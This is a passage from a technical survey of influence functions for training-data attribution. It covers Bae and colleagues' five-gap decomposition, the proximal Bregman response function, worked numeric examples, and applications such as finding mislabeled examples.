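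Lee and colleagues also found sign changes in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. Very early in training, learning from opening delimiters, such as brackets, helped the models predict closing ones, and vice versa, but this soon reversed. The scores came from a Bayesian influence function, which measures how losses vary together across parameter settings near a checkpoint and needs no inverse Hessian. The Pythia result is weaker evidence than the small network's, where the signs could be checked directly by retraining.

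Two newer methods estimate influence during a chosen part of training, and they fill the gaps between checkpoints differently. *Dynamic Influence Tracker* (2025) stores the batch order and learning rates so it can recompute the missing steps. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses public checkpoints and treats every example processed between two checkpoints as if the model had processed it at the earlier one. The approximation makes the method practical for long runs, but it gets worse if the model changes quickly between checkpoints.

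### Averaging over checkpoints and runs

If scores vary because of randomness in training, averaging should help. Bae and colleagues compared scores from one training run with averages over ten on FashionMNIST with its original labels. The figures are LDS values:

| Method | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Influence function | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE with averaged parameters | 0.42 | 0.48 |
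| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

(TRAK's ten networks each trained on half the data, so its improvement may not come from averaging alone.)

These figures also give a rough idea of how stable the scores are. Vary and colleagues treat differences caused by random seeds or the choice of checkpoint as noise whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of scores averaged, and use this to forecast the gain from a larger average. On that assumption, an increase from 0.30 to 0.45 means that the noise in one run's influence estimates has about 1.6 times the variance of the stable part, so predictions from two runs would have a correlation of only about 0.4. The same calculation gives correlations of about 0.7 for SOURCE and 0.9 for TracIn. TracIn's LDS is low, however, so its scores would be stable but inaccurate.

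These correlations describe predictions for random halves of the training set, and rankings of individual images could be less stable. *f-INE* (2025) introduces an attribution method based on hypothesis testing and compares the stability of its scores for individual examples with that of LESS, another attribution method. Across three training seeds, the standard deviation of an example's score relative to its mean was on average 64 percent lower with the new method than with LESS. However, dividing by the mean gives great weight to examples with scores near zero, and low variation does not show that the scores agree with retraining.

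Averaging checkpoints from one run is less likely to help than averaging separate runs. The checkpoints share an initialization and a batch order, so their errors probably don't cancel as independent errors would. Lee and colleagues add that if an example's influence changes sign during training, its helpful and harmful periods can offset each other in a sum over checkpoints. The sum may still describe the overall effect correctly, but it doesn't show when the example mattered.

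SOURCE does much better than an influence function computed at the final checkpoint of the same run, 0.46 against 0.30. But it also changes the damping and accounts for later training, so the difference can't be attributed to averaging alone. A version that uses less compute, by averaging the parameters within each segment before computing curvature and gradients, reached 0.42.

Training ten networks often takes too much compute. The data attribution library *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes a less demanding option that randomly switches off different units in one trained network and averages the resulting scores. This can reduce some of the noise, but every copy still comes from the same training run. Li and colleagues, who scored 3.8 million training examples for a 70-billion-parameter language model, note that methods that follow the whole run need checkpoints or update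 histories. Outsiders can't use these methods when a developer releases only the final parameters, but they can still set the damping to 1/(ηK) if they know the learning rate η and the number of steps K.

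## Five differences between an influence estimate and retraining

Unfinished training is one of several reasons why an influence estimate can disagree with retraining. Bae and colleagues (2022) separated five of these reasons. They started with retraining from scratch and turned it into an influence estimate one change at a time, to measure how much each change moved the result.

Let θ⁰ be the initial parameters and θˢ the parameters when training stopped, whether or not it had converged. As before, removing example z means setting ε to 1/n.

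| Procedure | Objective to minimize | Start | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-start retraining | J(θ) − εL(z, θ) | θ⁰ | – |
| Warm-start retraining | J(θ) − εL(z, θ) | θˢ | Warm-start gap |
| Penalty added | J(θ) − εL(z, θ) + ½λ‖θ − θˢ‖² | θˢ | Proximity gap |
| Training loss replaced | D(θ) − εL(z, θ) + ½λ‖θ − θˢ‖² | θˢ | Non-convergence gap |
| Linearized | ½(θ − θˢ)ᵀG(θ − θˢ) − ε∇L(z, θˢ)ᵀ(θ − θˢ) + ½λ‖θ − θˢ‖² | θˢ | Linearization error |
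| Influence estimate | The linearized objective, solved approximately | – | Solver error |

Here D(θ) measures how far the predictions on the training set have moved from those of the trained model. For a squared-error loss, it is half the average squared difference between the new predictions and the old ones. It is zero at θˢ, so even an unfinished model is already optimal for it, and the parameters move only because z has lost its weight. The objective with D defines the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). The linearized objective is quadratic, and setting its gradient to zero gives

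θ − θˢ = ε(G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z, θˢ),

which is the damped influence estimate with the Gauss-Newton Hessian.

The data 0, 0, 0, 4 can illustrate all five differences. Suppose training stopped at 0.6, we remove the 4, λ is 0.25, and LiSSA uses a step size of 0.4 and stops after three terms.

| Procedure | θ reached | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Cold-start retraining | 0 | – |
| Warm-start retraining | 0 | 0 |
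| Penalty added | 0.15 | +0.15 |
| Training loss replaced | −0.25 | −0.40 |
| Linearized | −0.08 | +0.17 |
| Influence estimate | 0.005 | +0.085 |

The sizes of the changes add up to about 0.8, yet the influence estimate is within 0.005 of cold-start retraining because changes in opposite directions cancel. The sum of the five sizes is therefore only an upper limit on the total disagreement. The sizes also depend on the order of the changes. Replacing the training loss before adding the penalty would make the proximity gap 0.28 instead of 0.15.

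### Where retraining starts

The loss for estimating a mean has a single minimum, so cold-start and warm-start retraining reach the same solution once both have converged, but they can reach different solutions when a loss has a line of equally good minima.

Suppose a model predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ and starts at θ = (0, 0). Its two training examples, A with features (1, 0) and B with features (0, 1), both have label 1. Under a squared-error loss, training ends at (1, 1), which fits both examples exactly. Without B, the loss depends only on θ₁, so every point on the line θ₁ = 1 is a minimum. Cold-start retraining moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0). Warm-start retraining begins at (1, 1), which is already on the line, and stays there.

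For a query identical to B, cold-start retraining without B raises the loss from 0 to ½, while warm-start retraining without B leaves it at 0. The influence estimate is also 0, because the model fits B perfectly and so the gradient of B's loss is 0. The model gets this query right only because it was trained on B, but neither warm-start retraining nor the influence estimate shows this.

Bae and colleagues explain that gradient descent on a quadratic loss ends at the minimum closest to its starting point. A network with more parameters than training examples usually has many minima, so the starting point also affects which one training reaches.

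Weight decay would remove the line of minima in this example, because the penalty on large parameters leaves a single optimum near (1, 0). Retraining would close the warm-start gap if it ran long enough to reach that optimum, but progress along the line is slow. With a weight decay of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.1, θ₂ shrinks by only about 10 percent in 1,000 steps.

### Damping as a penalty on movement

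Researchers add damping to make the curvature matrix invertible, but it also changes the quantity that the formula estimates. To see this, suppose training has converged at θ\*, and add a penalty on the squared distance from θ\* to the objective:

r(ε) = the θ that minimizes J(θ) − εL(z, θ) + ½λ‖θ − θ\*‖².

At the minimum the gradient is zero:

∇J(r(ε)) − ε∇L(z, r(ε)) + λ(r(ε) − θ\*) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε, as in the original derivation, and setting ε = 0 gives

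(H + λI) r′(0) = ∇L(z, θ\*).

So r′(0) = (H + λI)⁻¹∇L(z, θ\*), which is the damped formula. Damping of λ gives the first-order effect of removing z when the training objective includes a penalty of ½λ times the squared distance from the current parameters, θ\*. The penalty's gradient is zero at θ\*, so it doesn't shift the optimum the way ordinary weight decay does by pulling the parameters toward zero. It only restricts how far a deletion can move them.

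Analysts who choose different values of λ are therefore estimating the effects of slightly different interventions. This explains why LiSSA appeared more accurate than conjugate gradient in Koh and Liang's original experiments. Bae and colleagues traced the difference to the software, which used different damping strengths for the two solvers.

### Measuring the five components

Bae and colleagues measured the components in logistic regressions, fully connected networks, an eight-layer autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input), four convolutional networks and a two-layer transformer language model. They trained each model for K epochs, then removed 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time. Cold-start retraining ran for 3K/2 epochs from the original initialization, with the original batch order for the first K epochs. Every procedure that started from the trained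 parameters ran for another K/2 epochs, so the total training time was the same. They estimated influence using LiSSA with the Gauss-Newton Hessian and damping of 0.01 for the transformer and 0.001 for the other models.

After each deletion they compared neighboring procedures by the average distance between the two models' outputs on the training set:

| Model and data | Warm-start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
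|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two medical datasets | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Fully connected, concrete strength | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Fully connected, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 7.434 | 5.393 | 3.748 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
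| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| VGG13, MNIST | 7.389 | 4.872 | 8.601 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

(AlexNet is another convolutional image classifier, and Penn Treebank is a collection of English text. The autoencoder trained on all of MNIST. The other MNIST networks and the FashionMNIST network each used a tenth of the dataset.)

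In the neural networks, nearly all of the measured difference comes from the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps. The same four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 had proximity and non-convergence gaps between 2.9 and 6.5, while their linearization and solver errors were at most 0.073. In AlexNet on MNIST, however, the proximity gap was smaller than the solver error.

Using the full Hessian instead of the Gauss-Newton Hessian raised the solver error from 0.001 to 0.017 on the concrete data and from 0.007 to 0.009 on FashionMNIST. These errors are far below the largest gaps, so the choice of matrix can't account for most of the disagreement in these networks.

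The sizes are not comparable across models. The autoencoder has 784 outputs, so a distance of 20.7 corresponds to about 0.7 per output. A classifier's outputs are logits, the scores that the network converts into probabilities, and these can change a lot with little effect on the loss. If the correct logit in a two-class network leads by 10, the correct class already has a probability of 0.99995, so raising the lead to 17 produces a large distance but barely changes the loss.

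The components also don't determine how far the influence estimate is from cold-start retraining. For the fully connected network on MNIST, the distance could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.43, because the warm-start and non-convergence gaps could cancel almost exactly. For AlexNet, the warm-start gap is so much larger than the rest that the distance must be at least 13.

Much of each gap may have nothing to do with the deletion. In the four-number example, warm-start retraining moves θ from 0.6 to 1 even if no number is removed, or to 0.92 with the penalty. With D in place of the training loss, θ stays at 0.6, so the non-convergence gap is 0.32 without any deletion. The last third of cold-start retraining did not share the original run's batch order, so some of the warm-start gap could be random variation.

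The near-zero linearization errors also need careful interpretation. Deleting one image among thousands hardly changes the PBRF, so even a poor linear approximation would have a small absolute error. If the PBRF changed an output by 0.0004 and the approximation predicted no change, the error would round to 0.000 in the table. The high correlations between influence estimates and the PBRF are better evidence that the approximation is accurate.

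### What makes the components grow or shrink

Bae and colleagues then varied the training conditions for a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on a tenth of MNIST. (The effects of width and depth came up earlier.)

They varied the length of training from 100 to 9,000 epochs. The non-convergence gap shrank as training went on, as expected if the gradient of the training loss approaches zero. Stronger weight decay shrank every component. They suggest this is because it makes the objective behave more like a strictly convex one, which has a single optimum.

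Removing more examples at once sharply increased the linearization error, because the response function departs further from its linear approximation over a larger change. The warm-start gap also grew, because removing more data changes the shape of the loss more and makes the old parameters a less suitable starting point.

Raising the damping reduced the solver error, because the linear system became easier to solve, and the linearization error, because the parameters stayed closer to θˢ. But it widened the proximity gap. We can calculate the effect for the four numbers, this time with training complete at θ = 1. Removing the 4 changes the mean by −1.

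| Damping λ | Change with the penalty | Influence estimate | Proximity gap | Linearization error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 1 | −0.43 | −0.38 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| 4 | −0.16 | −0.15 | 0.84 | 0.01 |

At λ = 4, the influence function almost exactly predicts the effect of removing the 4 from the training data if damping also keeps the model's parameters close to their original values during retraining, but it misses 85 percent of the effect under ordinary retraining. A small linearization error is therefore weak evidence of accuracy when the damping is strong, since enough damping makes any smooth response function look linear.

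A wider proximity gap doesn't necessarily mean worse agreement with retraining, because the damping that widens it can also improve the ranking of examples in a network.

### Do cold and warm starts agree?

Basu and colleagues relied on warm-start retraining in their main experiments. They defended it by reporting that it gave parameters and correlations similar to those of retraining from scratch. This conflicts with the large warm-start gaps that Bae and colleagues measured.

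Their evidence is weaker than it looks. A small distance between parameters does not guarantee similar predictions, and deleting a single example also moves the parameters only a small distance, so the error from warm-starting could be as large as the effect being measured. Equal correlations also don't show that the cold-start and warm-start effects agree. If the influence estimates have a Pearson correlation of 0.3 with each set of effects, the correlation between the two sets can be anything from −0.82 to 1. If both correlations are 0.9, it must be at least 0.62, so comparing correlations is informative only where influence functions already work well.

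Differences in training may also explain the conflict. Basu and colleagues usually trained with weight decay of 0.001, and they ran their smaller networks for as many as 500,000 iterations. On Iris they used the whole dataset at every step, so there was no batch order to vary. Bae and colleagues used no weight decay in their fully connected networks and half as much as Basu and colleagues in their convolutional ones. They say that strong regularization and training to convergence shrink the warm-start and non-convergence gaps but don't reflect how people usually train neural networks. Epifano and colleagues saw the query's loss fluctuate during warm-start retraining on MNIST but settle smoothly on Iris.

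Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because the convolutional networks were trained with it and still showed large warm-start gaps. The choice of measure probably matters too, because a shift that is the same after every deletion counts fully toward the distance between outputs but doesn't change a correlation.

Bae and colleagues reported correlations for both kinds of retraining. Across eight combinations of network and dataset, the Spearman correlation between influence estimates and measured effects averaged 0.01 for cold starts and 0.13 for warm starts. With 20 deletions per combination, the standard error of each average is about 0.08 if the results are independent. Influence functions therefore predicted neither kind of retraining well. The theory predicts a higher correlation for warm starts, but the difference here could be due to chance, so these results can't show how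 much the starting point contributed.

### Gaps or errors?

Bae and colleagues call the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence components "gaps" because they see each as a difference between the answers to two questions. They count only the linearization and solver components as errors. Because both errors are small, they conclude that influence functions accurately answer a different question. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) keeps the names but describes the proximity gap as an error introduced by damping, and the non-convergence gap as an error introduced by parameters that are not a stationary point.

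The decomposition gives the distances between neighboring objectives, but it can't show which of these descriptions is right. Which distances count as errors depends on the objective one wants to solve. For someone who wants to know what retraining from scratch would do, all five are errors. One could also go further than Bae and colleagues and treat the linearized objective as the target. The linearization error would then become a gap too, and influence functions computed with an exact solver would be perfect by definition. So we need an independent reason to care about the question the PBRF answers.

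For the non-convergence gap there is a good one. Someone who asks what an example contributed does not want the answer mixed with the effect of training for longer. Bae and colleagues call that effect a nuisance and argue that, to this extent, influence functions are more useful than retraining. But a control run can remove this nuisance from the measurement. In an appendix, they subtracted the change produced by further training on the full dataset. For four fully connected networks, the Spearman correlations with influence estimates (here computed with the full Hessian) were:

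| Dataset | Ordinary warm start | Warm start minus control run |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Energy | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| MNIST | −0.14 | 0.53 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.24 | 0.52 |

Each correlation is imprecise, but all four rose, and their average went from 0.26 to 0.60. This is some of the paper's most favorable evidence for influence functions, because the comparison still uses the original training loss and has no penalty on movement. It suggests that a badly controlled measurement caused part of the poor agreement in these networks, and that the estimates carry information about real deletions, at least when retraining starts from the trained parameters.

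Treating the proximity gap as a change of question is less convincing. Analysts usually add damping for numerical reasons, and few people would want to know how a model changes under a penalty of 0.001 on moving its parameters. The penalty makes more sense as a stand-in for a limited number of training steps, but a default λ copied from another paper is unrelated to the length of training.

The warm-start gap is the hardest of the five differences to dismiss. In the two-parameter example, the influence function correctly predicts that a model already trained on B would not change if training continued without B. But someone who asks why the model gets the query right, or what it would have learned without B, needs the cold-start answer, which comes from retraining from scratch without it. Naming the gap does not make the estimate more useful for these questions.

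In the 2024 paper that introduced SOURCE, Bae and colleagues took up the usual question of how retrained models can be expected to behave. They listed the failure to account for multiple optima, and for the optimizer's preference among them, as shortcomings of influence functions. SOURCE also predicted the results of retraining better than influence functions did. So some of what the 2022 paper classed as a difference between questions was also error that a better estimator could reduce.

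## The proximal Bregman response function

According to Bae and colleagues, influence functions in neural networks approximate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) rather than the results of retraining. The PBRF is named after two penalties that keep a trained network close to its original state when one training example is down-weighted. The Bregman penalty discourages changes in the network's predictions on the training data, and the proximal penalty discourages changes in its parameters.

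### Bregman divergence

A Bregman divergence uses a convex function φ to measure how far a point u is from a point v. Draw the tangent to φ at v and follow it to u. The divergence is the height of φ above the tangent there:

Δ(u, v) = φ(u) − φ(v) − ∇φ(v)ᵀ(u − v).

A convex function never falls below its tangents, so the divergence is never negative, and it is zero when u equals v.

In the PBRF, φ is the loss on one training example as a function of the network's output, v is the output of the trained network and u is the new output. For squared error with label y, the divergence is

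Δ(u, v) = ½(u − y)² − ½(v − y)² − (v − y)(u − v) = ½(u − v)².

The label has dropped out, and only the change in the output matters.

The label also drops out for cross-entropy. Here u is a list of logits, one for each class, and the loss is log Σₖ exp(uₖ) − u_y. The last term is linear in u, so the tangent reproduces it exactly and it cancels. Writing q for the trained network's probabilities and p for the new ones, what remains is

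Δ(u, v) = log Σₖ exp(uₖ) − log Σₖ exp(vₖ) − Σₖ qₖ(uₖ − vₖ) = Σₖ qₖ log(qₖ/pₖ).

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Up to a constant, it is the cross-entropy with the trained network's own probabilities in place of the labels.

Suppose there are two classes and the trained network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9. If that probability falls to 0.8, the divergence is 0.037. If it rises to 0.97, the divergence is 0.053, even though the ordinary loss falls from 0.105 to 0.030. The Bregman term therefore penalizes changes to the trained network's predictions even when they are improvements.

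### The three terms

Let fᵢ(θ) be the network's output on example i, ℓᵢ the loss on that example as a function of the output, and θˢ the parameters at the end of training. The PBRF is the θ that minimizes

D(θ) − εL(z, θ) + ½λ‖θ − θˢ‖², where D(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ Δᵢ(fᵢ(θ), fᵢ(θˢ)).

The first term, D, replaces the training loss and has its minimum at θˢ. The second term reduces the weight on example z, so a higher loss on z lowers the objective. The third term matters most in directions where the parameters can move without changing any training prediction, because D stays constant there. The strength of this third term, λ, is the damping in the influence formula.

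The sum in D includes z itself, which has a surprising consequence at full removal, when ε = 1/n. The divergence for z is its loss minus the tangent to that loss. Subtracting the loss leaves only the tangent, with its sign reversed:

Δ_z(f_z(θ), f_z(θˢ)) − ℓ_z(f_z(θ)) = −∇ℓ_z(f_z(θˢ))ᵀ f_z(θ) + constant.

So the PBRF penalizes changes in the outputs on the other n − 1 examples and pushes the output on z in the direction that raises the loss on z. The force of this push is constant, and its size depends on how wrong the trained network is about z. If the network fits z exactly, the force is zero and the parameters stay at θˢ, even if a network trained without z would have been badly wrong about it.

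### The influence estimate as a first-order approximation

Bae and colleagues derived the link between the PBRF and the influence estimate for linear models and for a linearized version of the objective. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, give a more direct derivation that also covers nonlinear networks. Let Dᵢ again be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs on example i with respect to the parameters, and Bᵢ the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. The gradient of the Bregman term is

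∇D(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢᵀeᵢ, where eᵢ = ∇ℓᵢ(fᵢ(θ)) − ∇ℓᵢ(fᵢ(θˢ)).

At θˢ every eᵢ is zero, so the gradient is zero too. Differentiating again gives two kinds of terms. One is DᵢᵀBᵢDᵢ, and the other multiplies eᵢ by the second derivatives of the network's outputs. The second kind vanishes at θˢ, which leaves

∇²D(θˢ) = (1/n) Σᵢ DᵢᵀBᵢDᵢ = G.

The Gauss-Newton Hessian only approximates the curvature of the training loss, but it is the exact curvature of the Bregman term at θˢ. For example, if the model is f(θ) = θ² with a target of 1, the training loss has curvature −0.5 at θˢ = 0.5, while the Gauss-Newton term is 1. The Bregman term is ½(θ² − 0.25)², and its curvature at 0.5 is exactly 1.

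The rest follows the original derivation of the influence function. Let r(ε) be the minimizer of the PBRF objective. Its gradient there is zero:

∇D(r(ε)) − ε∇L(z, r(ε)) + λ(r(ε) − θˢ) = 0.

At ε = 0 the solution is θˢ. Differentiating with respect to ε at that point gives (G + λI) r′(0) = ∇L(z, θˢ), and therefore

r′(0) = (G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z, θˢ).

Multiplying by 1/n gives the damped Gauss-Newton estimate of the parameter change. The interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents the same result with the opposite sign, for adding weight to an example.

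The derivation does not assume that training converged, and it allows the training loss to have negative curvature at θˢ. But as Choi and colleagues emphasize, the result is local. It gives the slope at ε = 0 and doesn't guarantee that extrapolating along this slope to ε = 1/n is accurate, or even that the PBRF objective has a unique minimum there. ReLUs have kinks, so in networks that use them the derivation applies only where the required derivatives exist.

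### Four numbers and an unfinished run

Take the data 0, 0, 0, 4 again, with training stopped at θ = 0.6. With no damping, the PBRF for removing the 4 minimizes

½(θ − 0.6)² − ¼ · ½(θ − 4)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives (θ − 0.6) − ¼(θ − 4) = 0, so θ = −0.53. The parameter moves by about −1.13, while the influence estimate is −0.85.

Both numbers follow from the constant force, which is 3.4 in the negative direction because the model's output is 3.4 below the 4. The three zeros resist this force equally, so the PBRF moves by 3.4/3 = 1.13. The influence estimate is 3.4/4 = 0.85 because it also counts the resistance of the 4 itself. The leverage correction in linear regression fixes the same error.

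Neither number describes ordinary retraining, which would take θ from 0.6 to 0. The PBRF solution is below every number in the data because the zeros pull the prediction toward 0.6 instead of toward 0.

With λ = 1, the damping adds as much resistance as four more examples, so the PBRF moves by −3.4/7, or about −0.49, and the influence estimate is −3.4/8, or about −0.43. The correct answer under the PBRF is now less than half as large, although the data, the trained parameter and the deletion are unchanged. The estimate is also closer to that answer, at 87.5 percent of the PBRF's movement instead of 75 percent.

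### Agreement in trained networks

Bae and colleagues also compared influence estimates with the PBRF for the 20 random deletions in five of their MNIST networks. They minimized the PBRF objective from the trained parameters, then recorded the change in loss on test images. The table shows how well the influence estimates correlated with these changes and with the results of retraining:

| Network | Cold start, Spearman | Warm start, Spearman | PBRF, Spearman | PBRF, Pearson |
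|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

(A multilayer perceptron is a fully connected network. An appendix gives its Spearman correlation with the PBRF as 0.91 instead of 0.99.)

For the multilayer perceptron, the estimates rank the 20 deletions almost perfectly by their effect under the PBRF, but this ranking is unrelated to the effect of retraining from scratch. The difference is too large to be due to chance.

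The match is weaker in some of the convolutional networks. LeNet has the lowest Spearman correlation, 0.52, but with 20 deletions the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. It may therefore not differ from the correlations for VGG13 and ResNet-20, though it is clearly lower than the multilayer perceptron's. LeNet's Pearson correlation of 0.93 suggests that the estimates captured a few large effects and misordered many small ones. So even when the PBRF is the target, a ranking of the whole training set can be unreliable.

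Researchers can also use the PBRF to check their influence function calculations, since any disagreement between the two can come only from the linear approximation, the solver or errors in minimizing the PBRF objective.

In *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance*, Dhawan, Huang and colleagues (2023) treated direct minimization of the PBRF as the ground truth. They removed training points one at a time and measured the change in loss on each one. Their own approximation of the Bregman term, which does not require storing the training data, tracked these changes better than influence estimates computed with conjugate gradient. The standard estimate is therefore not always the best available approximation to the PBRF.

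*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used the PBRF to validate EK-FAC before applying it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The first tests used fully connected networks on regression data, MNIST and FashionMNIST, and a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. For each task, the researchers scored 500 random training examples, minimized the PBRF objective until convergence, and averaged the correlations between the estimates and the PBRF over ten runs with different test examples. EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, with far less computation when there were several queries. Both matched it better than a plain dot product of gradients did.

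They found the same pattern in a language model with 810 million parameters, using five queries, including one about inflation and one about shutting down an AI system. They could only approximate the PBRF for this model, by taking many optimization steps, and were not confident that such a large problem could be solved accurately.

These tests support using EK-FAC to approximate the PBRF, but they don't show that the PBRF describes training accurately. The comparison also favored methods that use the Gauss-Newton Hessian, because the PBRF has exactly that curvature at θˢ. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine how well the PBRF captures the aspects of training that interest them. They expect it to miss large nonlinear changes, such as the formation of complex circuits or the reorganization of internal representations.

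In 2026, Choi and colleagues still used the PBRF instead of retraining as the reference for judging estimates for groups of examples, in a logistic regression, a multilayer perceptron and a ResNet-9. They minimized the PBRF objective once per group and reused the resulting parameters for all 100 queries. A method that does better on such a test gives estimates closer to the PBRF, but they may not be any closer to the results of retraining.

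### How much of the agreement is built in

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions in neural networks are not necessarily fragile. The high correlations between influence estimates and the PBRF support this conclusion only if they aren't just a result of how the PBRF was defined, and if the PBRF is worth knowing.

Some of the agreement follows from how the PBRF is defined. Its objective has the estimator's damping as a penalty, the estimator's curvature matrix as its Hessian and the estimator's starting point as its minimum, so the two provably agree for a small enough ε. One can construct a matching target for other estimators too. For instance, the dot product of gradients approximates, to first order, the effect of minimizing −εL(z, θ) + ½‖θ − θˢ‖², but this would be a poor reason to call the dot product reliable.

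At full removal, however, the influence estimate and the PBRF can disagree even in a linear model. In the earlier model θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, with training examples A and B, only B involves θ₂, and its label is 1. If training stopped at θ₂ = 0.99 and the damping is 0.001, the influence estimate for removing B is a change in θ₂ of about −0.01. Under the PBRF, no other example constrains B's output, so only the damping limits the change in θ₂, which is −5. The PBRF then predicts about −4 for an input on which a model trained without B would predict 0.

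If there are 6,000 training examples instead of two, and B is still the only one that involves θ₂, the same damping gives an estimate of −0.0014 and a PBRF change of −0.0017. The damping of 0.001 is now large compared with the curvature from a single example, so omitting that example's curvature makes little difference.

The MNIST experiments used the same damping and about 6,000 images. Some of their agreement may have the same cause, although an image can contribute far more curvature in a neural network than B does here. The high correlations are real for networks with this amount of data and damping, but they don't show that the match would hold with much weaker damping or with examples that the network can fit only by memorizing them.

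The measured PBRF is also approximate, because Bae and colleagues minimized the objective for half the original number of epochs, at a tenth of the original learning rate. For the multilayer perceptron, that is about 23,000 steps. If the original learning rate was 0.1, one of the values they tried, these steps would cover only about a fifth of the distance to the minimum in a direction where the damping was the only curvature. Grosse and colleagues ran the minimization until convergence in their tests on small networks, which makes those tests more convincing in this respect.

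### Uses that do not depend on retraining

Many people compute influence scores to predict how deleting or adding training documents would change the next model. If the scores don't track the results of retraining, people can still use them to choose which changes to test, but they need to retrain the model to see the effects.

The PBRF does not show how a network would behave if it had never trained on an example, because it starts with the trained network and pushes it away from that example. An example seen early in training may have helped form features that the network later used for thousands of others. The PBRF keeps the predictions on those other examples close to their trained values, so it can't measure how much they depended on the first example.

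Bae and colleagues reply that influence functions are usually applied to tasks that don't need exact leave-one-out effects, such as finding influential or mislabeled examples and designing data poisoning attacks, in which someone alters training data to make a model misbehave. The reply is weakest for finding influential examples, because which examples count as influential depends on whether influence is defined by retraining or by the PBRF. It is stronger for tasks that concern the finished network.

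*Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) describes one such task, activation steering, which changes a language model's internal activations as it runs to shift its output toward or away from a concept. The paper builds on methods that weight every example of the concept equally, but gives more weight to examples with high influence scores.

Dixon and colleagues use the PBRF to explain why this should help. The inverse curvature matrix gives little weight to directions in which a small movement would change many existing predictions. An example therefore scores highly if training on it would promote the concept without changing much else. Someone steering a finished model wants such examples and doesn't need to know what the model would have been like without them. The method did better than existing ones at reducing toxic text, inducing concepts and increasing truthfulness.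 These results show that the scores were useful but don't test the explanation, because the researchers didn't measure the PBRF.

In another case, Schioppa and colleagues corrected mispredictions in language and vision models by taking a few more training steps on the most influential examples. This also starts from the trained parameters and changes them only slightly, so a local estimate is appropriate.

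Other applications refer to the PBRF in their theory. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) includes a proposition that its linearized estimate approximately minimizes the PBRF objective. This gives the score a definite meaning in a network that has not converged. The proposition does not establish that the score separates contaminated prompts from clean ones, which has to be tested empirically.

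### Finding mislabeled examples

To test their reply, Bae and colleagues took a tenth of MNIST, gave random labels to 10 percent of its images and trained a multilayer perceptron on this data. For each image they calculated self-influence, which is how much removing the image from the training set changes the network's loss on it. They then simulated a person who inspects the images in order of this score and corrects any wrong labels.

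When images were inspected in the order given by their PBRF scores, the first 20 percent contained more than 80 percent of the mislabeled ones. Influence functions performed similarly. Inspecting the same number of images at random would find about 20 percent of the mislabeled ones.

This is good evidence that influence scores can help clean a dataset, even though the estimates for similar networks didn't predict the effects of retraining. It doesn't show that the scores help because they approximate the PBRF. Random inspection is an easy baseline to beat, and a simpler score, such as the loss on each training image, might also have found many of the errors.

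The four-point regression from the discussion of leverage, y = θx with a best fit of θ = 2, shows how a method can succeed at either detection or accuracy without succeeding at both. The label −3 looks like a sign error.

| Example | Training loss | Estimated self-influence | True self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 7) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 7.5 |
| (1, −3) | 12.5 | 2.08 | 2.4 |
| (1, 3), either copy | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.1 |

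The suspicious example ranks first by the influence estimate, but (3, 7) ranks first by the true effect of removal. In this model the undamped PBRF equals the true effect, because training has converged and the loss is quadratic. An inspector using an accurate estimate of either quantity would therefore have checked (3, 7) first, which is the wrong example. Training loss also identifies the suspicious example and takes almost no extra computation.

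Better approximations don't always find more errors. Schioppa and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which keeping only the leading directions of the Hessian found mislabeled examples better than using the full matrix. Detection also failed in Karthikeyan and Søgaard's test with stamped and relabeled letters. Success at detection supports using influence functions to find errors, but they need to be tested on each new kind of data.

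### The objection about convexity

Schioppa and colleagues object that the PBRF account relies crucially on convexity, whereas their own theory also covers a Hessian with negative eigenvalues. The PBRF requires the loss to be convex in the network's outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are. It does not require convexity in the parameters, which the training loss of a deep network lacks.

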